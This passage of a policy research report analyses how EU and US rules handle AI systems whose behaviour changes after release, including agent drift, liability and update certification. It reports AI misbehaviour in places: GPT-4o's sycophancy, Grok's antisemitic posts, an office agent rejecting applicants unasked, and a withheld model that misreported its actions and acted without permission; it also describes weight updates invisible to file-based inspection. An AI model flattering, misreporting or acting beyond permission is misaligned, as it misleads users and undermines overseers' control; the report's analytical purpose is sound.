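The other provision is Article 15(4), which requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The recruitment agent could easily create such a feedback loop. It ranks people with employment gaps low, managers rarely interview them, and the agent records the lack of interviews as further evidence of what managers want. On the narrow reading, this specific duty wouldn't apply, even though the loop would work the same way as one created by changes to the model's weights.

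A court could also decide that the two phrases have different meanings, so that an agent with a memory exhibits "adaptiveness" but doesn't "continue to learn". Nannini and colleagues come close to this reading. They include memory in their account of adaptiveness, but in their discussion of substantial modification, they use "continuous learning" for updated weights and altered decision boundaries, and discuss lasting memory separately.

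### Why drift is hard to measure against the rule

Nannini and colleagues divide an agent's changes in use into three groups.

| Kind of change | Example in the recruitment agent | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | It chooses between listed tools and reads documents it has retrieved | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it |
| Learning after release | It fine-tunes its model on recruiters' reactions | Possibly, if the initial assessment did not cover it |
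| Emergent drift | Its notes gradually change how it ranks people, or it combines tools in a way nobody expected | The provider may be unable to tell |

Their argument about drift starts from the test in Article 3(23) of whether a change went beyond what the provider foresaw. To apply it, the provider has to separate a real change from the ordinary variation in a language model's answers. That requires a record of everything that could have affected the agent's behaviour at a given time, including its tools, its memory and the policies that applied to it. If the provider hasn't defined and saved this "runtime state", it can't restore an earlier version for comparison, and substantial modification becomes, in their words, "unmeasurable by design".

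For example, suppose the agent shortlists 30% of the women in a fixed set of test applications in January and 26% in April. The figure could vary between runs even if the agent hadn't changed. If the vendor saved the agent's January state, it can run both versions 20 times on the same applications. Results of 29–31% for January and 25–27% for April would show that the agent had drifted. The vendor could then remove the new notes a few at a time to find the cause. Without the saved state, it couldn't find out how much the January figure would have varied.

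"Unmeasurable" slightly overstates the problem. The Act's requirements are fixed standards, so an authority could test the April version for accuracy or bias without knowing anything about the January version. Nannini and colleagues also cite a study by Rath that used a stability index to track drift in groups of agents, although the decline wasn't linear. Without the record, though, an authority can't trace a failure to a particular change or decide whether the provider had foreseen that change. Under Article 3(23), whether the provider had foreseen it determines whether the system needs a new assessment.

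They recommend saving versions of the agent's state at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and setting thresholds that trigger a review. Saving an agent's state is awkward because its notes often contain personal data. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026. The authority wants providers to keep the memories of different users and tasks separate, limit how long they last, and make them erasable. A vendor that deletes an applicant's data from the live memory would presumably have to delete it from the saved copies too, and could not then restore the January version exactly.

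The EU's general product rules have a similar problem. The Blue Guide's test for a substantially modified product assumes a separate event, such as a software patch, after which somebody makes the product available again. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent can drift without any such event, while the same customer keeps using the same copy. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

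Their boldest conclusion is that companies cannot lawfully place a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market, because nobody could show that it meets the requirements for oversight, accuracy and logging. They described this as current law in April 2026, but the July amendments have since postponed those requirements. For a recruitment agent, the conclusion is therefore better read as a forecast for December 2027. If they are right, a vendor could not defend itself by arguing that no single memory was a substantial modification, because the system would have failed to comply from the start.

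### A high-risk use that nobody chose

Unlike the recruitment agent, a general office agent has no assessed purpose, and it may take up a high-risk task on its own. Suppose a company tells such an agent to clear the backlog in a shared inbox. The agent finds 300 job applications, ranks them, invites ten people to interview and rejects the rest. Software sold for that task would be a high-risk system.

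CERRE finds that Article 25(1)(c), which covers changes of purpose, is "not well-suited" to this situation. The provision presupposes a decision to change the purpose, but here the purpose emerged from the agent's own behaviour. There is also no earlier conformity assessment to compare it with. CERRE leaves open whether the agent's provider or the company that was using it should be responsible.

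The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly answer this in paragraph 12. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the system's intended purpose "to also encompass high-risk use cases", particularly when those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, if advertisements show an agent sorting CVs, forbidding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude that use.

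The result for the inbox therefore depends on how the provider marketed the agent and what the company asked for.

| How the provider presents the agent | What the company asks for | Who is probably the provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office work, with no consistent limits | "Clear the inbox" | The agent's provider, from the day of release |
| For invoices and scheduling, with recruitment clearly excluded everywhere | "Rank these applicants" | The company, because it changed the purpose |
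| For invoices and scheduling, with recruitment clearly excluded everywhere | "Clear the inbox" | Unclear |

Paragraph 12 resolves the first case without a theory of drift, because the high-risk use was always part of the agent's purpose. It doesn't resolve the third case, in which the provider ruled out the use and the company never asked for it. The Commission also says that providers must assess the intended use before release, so an agent's later behavior wouldn't by itself change its classification.

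The paragraph may also be open to challenge in court. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the *provider* intends, and the Act has a separate term for reasonably foreseeable misuse. By inferring intention partly from what is foreseeable, the Commission distinguishes the two less sharply than the Act does. Applied literally, the paragraph could also make most general-purpose assistants high-risk, since few jobs fall outside the uses their makers advertise. Providers would probably respond by adding exclusions to all their materials, which would move more agents into the unclear third case.

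Paragraph 75 of the draft addresses agents by name. When several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the European Commission treats the combination as one system for classification. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. A vendor couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent summarise CVs, another score the summaries and a third write the rejections. But the combined purpose must still be *intended*, so the paragraph doesn't help with the inbox example. It also covers only whether a combination is high-risk, not whether a change to one agent modifies the whole.

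These passages could still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The text was still a draft on 3 September, when *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by the democracy organisation EPD, analysed its provisions on elections. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be a natural place to address CERRE's question.

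### More capability without more training

For general-purpose models, the main rule on third-party changes relies on training compute. Goemans and colleagues explain why this rule can miss important changes. They call improvements that don't come from advances in the base model "non-model gains" and describe three main sources of them.

- **Inference gain** comes from using more computation to answer each question. By repeatedly combining its own attempts at an answer, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times more tokens.
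- **Systems gain** comes from tools, prompts and software that coordinates several agents. Goemans and colleagues cite an elaborate system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025.
- **Asset gain** comes from resources that the model's developer didn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. In earlier research that they cite, specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute.

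Some of these gains involve changing the weights. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow use as a systems gain, and developers often exploit specialised data by training on it, so the figure of 1,000 isn't evidence about unchanged models. The results for Qwen3 and DeepSeek do apply to unchanged models, because extra computation at the time of use doesn't alter the weights. Goemans and colleagues also say that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully extend what the models can do. Many of them work for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators shifted some attention from model developers to the firms that build on their models, but they argue for adding to rules on models, not replacing them.

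The Commission's one-third threshold counts only training compute, so it doesn't capture gains made without training. Generating a token takes roughly 2N operations for a model with N parameters, compared with 6N for training on one. A model that generates as many tokens in use as it saw in training uses a third of its original training compute. A third party that used that much compute for further training would reach the threshold for becoming the model's provider, but if it used the same amount to run an agent, none of it would count.

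The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is broader. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk must write a report on each model's risks and update it if they have reason to think their argument that those risks are acceptable no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, access to additional tools, or more computation when it runs. A developer that gives its model a code debugger might therefore have to revisit the risk report even though the model's weights are the same.

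This trigger suits agents better than a compute threshold does, but it applies to fewer companies. The Code is voluntary, and the relevant chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The European Commission presents the Code as a practical compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only those standards create a legal presumption that a provider complies. Also, the duty to update falls on the model's developer, who may not know which tools customers have connected. CERRE thinks providers with many customers may find it difficult or even impossible to monitor every use.

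### When the weights change but the file doesn't

A memory changes a model's behaviour while the weights stay fixed. Liu, Lu and colleagues developed a method that changes the weights but leaves the released file the same. It exploits the way companies compress models. A compressed "4-bit" file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a group of weights, so many slightly different weights round to the same code. For instance, if neighbouring codes stand for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3.

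*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model only within these intervals. For example, a weight can move from 0.30 to 0.33, but not to 0.36. The running model uses 0.33, but compressing it again with the original scales produces the original compressed code. The update is stored in a separate file, and the operator can subtract it.

On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the method taught the models 83–99% of a set of real facts by changing weights within these intervals. Compressing the updated weights reproduced the original code for every weight under the constraint. But the training also affected other abilities. After one sequence of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was 13.7 points lower. It had already dropped 8.2 points after the first update, before the researchers issued a new version of the file.

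Liu and colleagues present this as a way to keep a certified version recoverable, and explicitly do not claim that the original validation carries over to the updated model. That caution matters legally because Article 3(23) concerns changes to the AI system, and the system people use runs on the updated weights. An unforeseen update that made a high-risk system too inaccurate would therefore still be a substantial modification. An inspector who only compared the company's model file with the certified one would find no difference. To notice the change, the inspector would have to ask for the update file or test the running system.

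### US bank guidance that leaves agents out

US bank regulators exclude agents from their guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and says "they are not within the scope of this guidance".

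The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score based on logistic regression seems to fit this definition, and a bank would use the guidance to test, validate and monitor it. If the bank replaced the score with an agent that reads an applicant's records and drafts a lending decision, the guidance would no longer apply, although the agent would be harder to validate.

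In the EU, an agent that assesses borrowers clearly meets the AI Act's definition. The Commission's guidelines leave room to argue that logistic regression does not, because a method's long history counts towards excluding it. This is nearly the opposite of the US, where methods were excluded because they were new.

The US exclusion has less practical effect than it sounds, because the guidance is not enforceable. The OCC says examiners won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks are still expected to manage their agents. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post for banks that use agents, says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The agencies also said they would soon ask for information on how banks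 use AI, including agents. Until they issue something more specific, a bank whose lending agent has built up a year of notes about borrowers has to decide for itself when the agent needs another validation.

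## What happens to oversight when behaviour changes and no new review is triggered?

When an AI system's behaviour changes and no rule requires a new review, oversight depends mainly on the provider noticing the change. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the problem became known only after people had started using the changed product. The duties that EU law imposes after approval could help with high-risk systems, but they don't cover most general chatbots and coding tools. From 9 December 2026, EU product liability law should also give some injured people a claim, whether or not anyone reviewed the change.

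### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a retrained version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guide reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

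A small shift in the weight of each score can change which reply training favours. Suppose training rewards a weighted average of the main score and the user rating, with a weight of w on the user rating. An honest reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply then averages 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The honest reply scores higher when w is 0.2, but the flattering one scores higher once w exceeds about 0.29.

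OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, although users' approval had also helped make the model sycophantic.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the update's first release and its full withdrawal. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update in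 advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

### Old instructions in Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that prepares the model's instructions and accidentally added a set of old ones, according to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The old instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

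xAI noticed the replies the next morning and disabled Grok on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. Its engineers found the cause by experimenting with the instructions to see which lines produced the behaviour. The underlying model had not changed. xAI said that it normally tests each new model alone and again once it is connected to X, but it didn't explain how the faulty update got past those checks.

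Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed only the accidental update, and outsiders had little way to check this. The company publishes Grok's system prompts, but the blogger Willison found that the accidental update's line about political correctness did not appear in their published history. Anyone following the public prompts could have seen the weekend edit but not the change xAI blamed.

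### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented case from 2026 concerns the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in quality to three changes in the software around its models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users faced very long waits. It reversed this on 7 April, after 34 days.
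- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it told the models to write at most 25 words between uses of tools and normally at most 100 in a final answer. This made the code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

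Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could confirm them. The company began investigating in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce.

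The word limit had also passed several weeks of testing. Only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations did one of them show a 3% drop. A fall of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a coding agent completes 80% of its test tasks and a new instruction lowers this to 77%. If engineers test each version on 300 different tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/300 + 0.77 × 0.23/300) ≈ 0.034,

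or 3.4 percentage points, which is more than the drop itself. They would need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number, but the engineers would still have to choose tasks that the instruction affects.

### Would any rule have required a review?

None of the main rules on changes would clearly have required a new review in these cases, even if today's rules had applied in 2025.

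| Rule | ChatGPT update | Grok's instructions | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: substantial modification of a high-risk system | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| European Commission's compute threshold for modified models | No, because the original provider did the training | No, because nobody trained the model | No, because nobody trained the model |
| California's SB 53: report on a "substantially modified" frontier model | Possibly, if the model was large enough | Probably not | Probably not |

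The EU's rule on substantial modification applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, but not general conversation or programming. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot could still count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. If ChatGPT were high-risk on that basis, the April update might well have been a substantial modification, since OpenAI planned the retraining but not the sycophancy.

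The EU's voluntary Code of Practice makes some developers revisit their risk reports, for example after a material change in a model's capabilities. This is better suited to catching increased danger than to catching other changes, such as a model flattering users more or getting worse at programming.

The AI Act's test would work better if the same faults appeared in a high-risk system. If a recruitment agent lost its earlier reasoning halfway through a list of applicants and ranked the rest inconsistently, that would be an unforeseen change affecting accuracy. But the vendor would first have to discover it, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of its bug, even with engineers looking for it.

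### What duties after approval can detect

The AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems several duties that continue after approval, though these have not yet taken practical effect. The table shows how they would apply to the CV-ranking tool that gradually came to favour applicants from two or three employers.

| Duty | What it requires | How it could help with the CV tool | What it could miss |
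|---|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life | The vendor compares shortlists from January and December | Any pattern that nobody measures |
| Logging (Article 12) | The system can automatically record relevant events | An investigator reconstructs when the rankings began to shift | Anything that the logs leave out |
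| Feedback loops (Article 15(4)) | The provider limits the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs | The vendor stops the tool from learning only from candidates it ranked highly itself | Drift with another cause |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | The provider reports certain harms to the authorities | Authorities learn of discrimination | Harm that nobody recognises |

Post-market monitoring is the most useful of these for slow change, because it doesn't depend on anyone identifying a modification. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. That could help the hospital whose ward monitor issued late alerts because another vendor had improved its risk scores. The monitor's vendor would have a reason to check whether the scores it received still meant the same thing.

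However, the provider decides what to measure. OpenAI monitored ChatGPT before and after the April update, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

Logs help explain a change that somebody already suspects. Ferrario and Hatherley connect logs with monitoring and with identifying substantial modifications. For Grok, a useful log would have contained the complete instructions sent to the model, because the user's post and the reply alone would not have shown the added lines.

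The rule on feedback loops is meant to prevent problems, so it could help even if nobody is watching for drift. ChatGPT's sycophancy came from such a loop, in which users rewarded agreeable answers and training then produced more of them. But OpenAI retrained the model separately and then replaced the old version. A provider that updated a high-risk system in this way could argue that the rule did not apply because the system did not "continue to learn".

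The rules allow incident reports to arrive after a fault has ended. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, while Grok's fault lasted 16 hours and ChatGPT's about five days. A report could still warn the authorities about similar products, but it is less likely to expose a biased ranking tool. Breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights can count as serious incidents, but a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot know that the tool rejected everyone with a similar background.

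### The AI Office's power to evaluate models

Since August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. It doesn't have to wait for a new release or a substantial modification, so in principle it could test a model twice, six months apart, and ask the provider to explain any difference.

Such evaluations happen only occasionally. A test of the model alone would have missed both Grok's added instructions and Claude Code's faults, so the Office would have to test the product as people use it. If the product changes every few hours, even a thorough evaluation would cover a version that had been replaced before the results arrived.

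By late November, the Commission was still gathering information about recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

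### Checks tied to a release

A check before release can stop a problem before it reaches anyone, which none of these duties can do. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a company statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had got worse in three ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

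After the ChatGPT episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, including deception, block a launch even if other results looked good. Its decision on Astra is consistent with that promise. But the company was checking its own model and could have weighed the evidence differently, as it did in April 2025.

The 2026 US framework for government access to models also relies on examination before release. It lets the government examine a finished model, but Grok's fault began with an update to the code around the model, and an agent can develop harmful behaviour from its own notes without any new release.

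Frequent updates are a problem for release checks too. If an outside review takes two days and a company produces a new version every five hours, nine more versions will be ready before the first review ends. The reviewers could examine the company's update process instead, much as the FDA reviews change plans for medical devices, but they would then depend on the company's tests for each version.

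### What users can know about a change

Even if the provider has tested an update properly, the people who rely on the system may not know what has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley call this "update opacity". It occurs when even an expert user can't explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. This differs from the usual complaint that AI is a black box, since a user might understand the latest recommendation fairly well and still not know why it has changed since last week.

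This matters because people learn from experience when to trust a system. Suppose a recruiter has found that about 60% of applicants who score above 80 do well at interview. An update changes the scores, and now only 45% do. The recruiter keeps trusting scores above 80 because nothing on the screen looks different. This could happen even if the update made the tool more accurate overall, for example by ranking low-scoring applicants better.

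Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways the information can fail to help users. Sometimes nobody has recorded it in a usable form. Sometimes it exists but is in technical documents or in another department. Sometimes users have it but can't use it, as when a doctor treating an emergency has no time to read an update notice.

They don't recommend announcing every change, because users would soon ignore the notices. They also wouldn't stop updates, because a frozen system gradually becomes less suited to its surroundings. The AI Act identifies changes that matter for compliance, and engineers' monitoring tools detect changes in data and performance. But an update can stay within the approved limits and look normal to engineers while still altering how much a doctor should rely on a warning.

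All three companies told users too little. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had left out too much. Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning setting, but most of them kept it. The company published its full explanation only after fixing all three problems. A user quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing test results based on an older one. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. That complaint is understandable, though for part of the time Anthropic did not know what had gone wrong.

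Companies may also fail to share information, because the AI Act does not appear to require a firm that modifies a general-purpose model to notify the original provider. If 30 firms fine-tune the same model and five find the same fault, each may treat it as an isolated mistake. The original provider is best placed to see the pattern, but it may never hear about any of these cases.

### Liability when nobody reviewed the change

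If oversight fails and somebody is hurt, the victim may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive counts software as a product and covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

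The directive addresses learning more directly than most of the AI Act does. Under Article 7(2)(c), a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. Learning does not by itself make a product defective.

Suppose a company releases an app in January 2027 that recommends insulin doses and keeps learning from its users' readings. The app is safe at release, but by June it recommends a dangerously high dose and a patient ends up in hospital. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect is due to software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, so the company probably can't avoid liability by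 showing that the app was safe at release.

This avoids the question that causes much trouble under the AI Act, because the patient doesn't need to identify which update made the app a new product or prove that any update was a substantial modification. The company can also be liable for not providing an update if the app needed one to stay safe and the company was still in control.

The company could still try another defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The relevant time includes the day of release and the whole period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control. If researchers had described the dangerous learning pattern in March, the company would find it hard to argue in June that nobody could have discovered the problem.

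A hospital that altered the app could become liable in the company's place. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This defence makes sense if somebody replaces a car's brakes and the airbag fails, but it is much harder to apply to fine-tuning, whose effects aren't confined to one part of a model.

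If the original manufacturer consented to the modification, it still has control under the directive's definition and can remain liable. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has probably consented. It is less clear whether a general licence to modify downloadable weights counts as consent. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

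### Proving what the system was like

A patient can't easily prove how an app behaved on a particular day, especially if the company has since replaced it. Under the directive, once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

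The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal. A company that saved every version of its model could therefore have to hand over damaging test results, while one that deleted old versions might have nothing to disclose. This would give companies a reason to delete old versions. The presumption for excessively difficult cases reduces the problem, as does a further presumption for products that break mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If a law required the company to keep logs to prevent that kind of harm, missing logs could count against it.

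### Harms and countries left out

The directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, along with the losses that follow. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised.

These limits would exclude most of the harm in the three cases. A ChatGPT user might have a claim if flattery contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness, though causation would be hard to prove. People who were merely offended by Grok's posts would have no claim, nor would a company that lost working time because Claude Code wrote worse programs. An applicant who lost a job because of a biased ranking would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination law.

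The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are divided over reviving AI liability rules. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that liability without fault might not work, could discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

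At first, a victim's rights will also depend on the country. EU directives require member states to change their national laws, and a victim generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws. Twelve other states had draft legislation, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress.

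Germany's parliament has since passed its product liability bill, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The vote had been scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release reports that the bill passed that week. The German rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. In Austria, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

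Older products are a longer-lasting gap, because the previous directive, from 1985, still applies to anything that reached the market before 9 December 2026. An app launched in 2024 may have learned or changed so much by 2028 that little of its original behaviour remains. A person it injures may then have to argue that it became a new product and prove when, a question that does not otherwise arise under the new directive.

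## Which proposals would close the gaps, and have any been tested?

None of the main proposals would catch every kind of change after release. The FDA's change plans are already in use. Of the other proposals, only two have been tested in experiments. One is a statistical check on whether an update changed a model's answers only where its developer said it would. It works for multiple-choice answers but not for open-ended chat. The other lets an agent change its own instructions only if the change passes a test, and it has been tried once, in a simulation without a language model. The cases for clearer guidance, for triggers based on behaviour and for regulating developers instead of models rest on argument and on experience in other industries.

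### Guidance on which changes count

The easiest remedy is for the European Commission to explain what "substantial modification" means, in the guidelines it is already preparing. CERRE recommends that the guidelines start with criteria for when a change is likely to affect compliance. A change would qualify if it adds functions that create new or greater risks, or if it significantly affects the system's performance or qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability.

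CERRE would also sort changes by the layer at which they happen.

| Layer | Some of CERRE's examples | A possible change to the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning on different data, distillation, unlearning | The vendor retrains it on applications from another country |
| System | New tools or data sources, revised system prompts | It starts reading applicants' social media posts |
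| Safeguards | Reconfigured filters, different safety thresholds | The vendor removes the cap on applicants from one employer |
| Organisation | New arrangements for human oversight or monitoring | Recruiters stop reading applications that the tool ranks low |

The organisational layer is the most useful addition, because it covers changes that a purely technical list would miss. If recruiters used to read every application and now read only the top 20, the tool has far more influence over who gets a job, even though nobody has changed the software. A vendor could object that Article 3(23) requires a "change to an AI system" and that this isn't one. The guidelines would have to address that objection without amending the article, which they have no power to do.

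Finally, CERRE suggests listing changes that count and changes that do not. EU medical device regulators have published such guidance for software, with a flowchart and examples of both kinds. Lists make the law more predictable, especially for the engineers who make the changes, and CERRE wants both engineers and lawyers to be able to use the guidance.

The drawback is that lists become outdated. A list written in 2022 would probably have mentioned retraining but not an agent that keeps notes about managers. CERRE itself warns that rigid criteria may quickly lag behind technology and business practice. The sensible compromise is to treat the lists as examples and apply the general criteria to anything they don't mention, although this loses some of the predictability that made the lists attractive.

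Even if better guidance established that a significant change in bias matters, a vendor would still have to find out whether an overnight update had caused one.

### Certifying where an update acted

The AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes assumes that a provider can show an update did what it was supposed to do and little else. Usama and Qadir knew of no method that produced such evidence for language models, so they developed one. It has four steps:

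1. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect, such as medical questions. The developer also publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if somebody edited the text later.
2. The developer trains the new version.
3. The old and new versions answer the same sample of questions. The developer counts how often their answers differ outside the declared area, a rate that Usama and Qadir call leakage.
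4. The developer keeps sampling until there is enough evidence to certify that leakage is below a limit, such as 5%.

Nobody has to know the correct answers, because the method only compares two versions. A developer could therefore use ordinary questions from users.

The guarantee is that an update whose leakage exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of getting a certificate. Suppose the limit is 2%. If the true leakage is at least that high, the probability that n answers in a row all stay the same is at most

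0.98ⁿ,

which falls below 5% at n = 149. However, developers like to check results as they arrive and stop when they look good. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir repeated a standard test after every five answers and wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%. Their own tests remain valid however often the developer looks. The price is a larger sample: an update with no leakage needs 172 answers under the faster test and 451 under a more flexible one.

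Measuring total change would not work, because a useful update is supposed to change some answers. In one experiment, 18.4% of the questions were medical, and a medical update changed the answers to 22.1% of them. Those changes alone affected about 4% of all answers, so a 2% limit on total change would have ruled out the update even if no other answers had changed.

### Medical updates that changed legal answers

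Usama and Qadir tried the method on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. The update methods included full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, training on preferences, direct editing of facts, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model.

The table shows leakage for four LoRA updates, first with ordinary training and then with a remedy called anchoring.

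| Update | Ordinary training | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% |

No ordinary LoRA update received a certificate, even at the 5% limit. Only a third of the answers changed by the Qwen medical update were to medical questions. Most of the changes outside the declared subject did not show up in average scores. Across the four updates, accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, although 7–13% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

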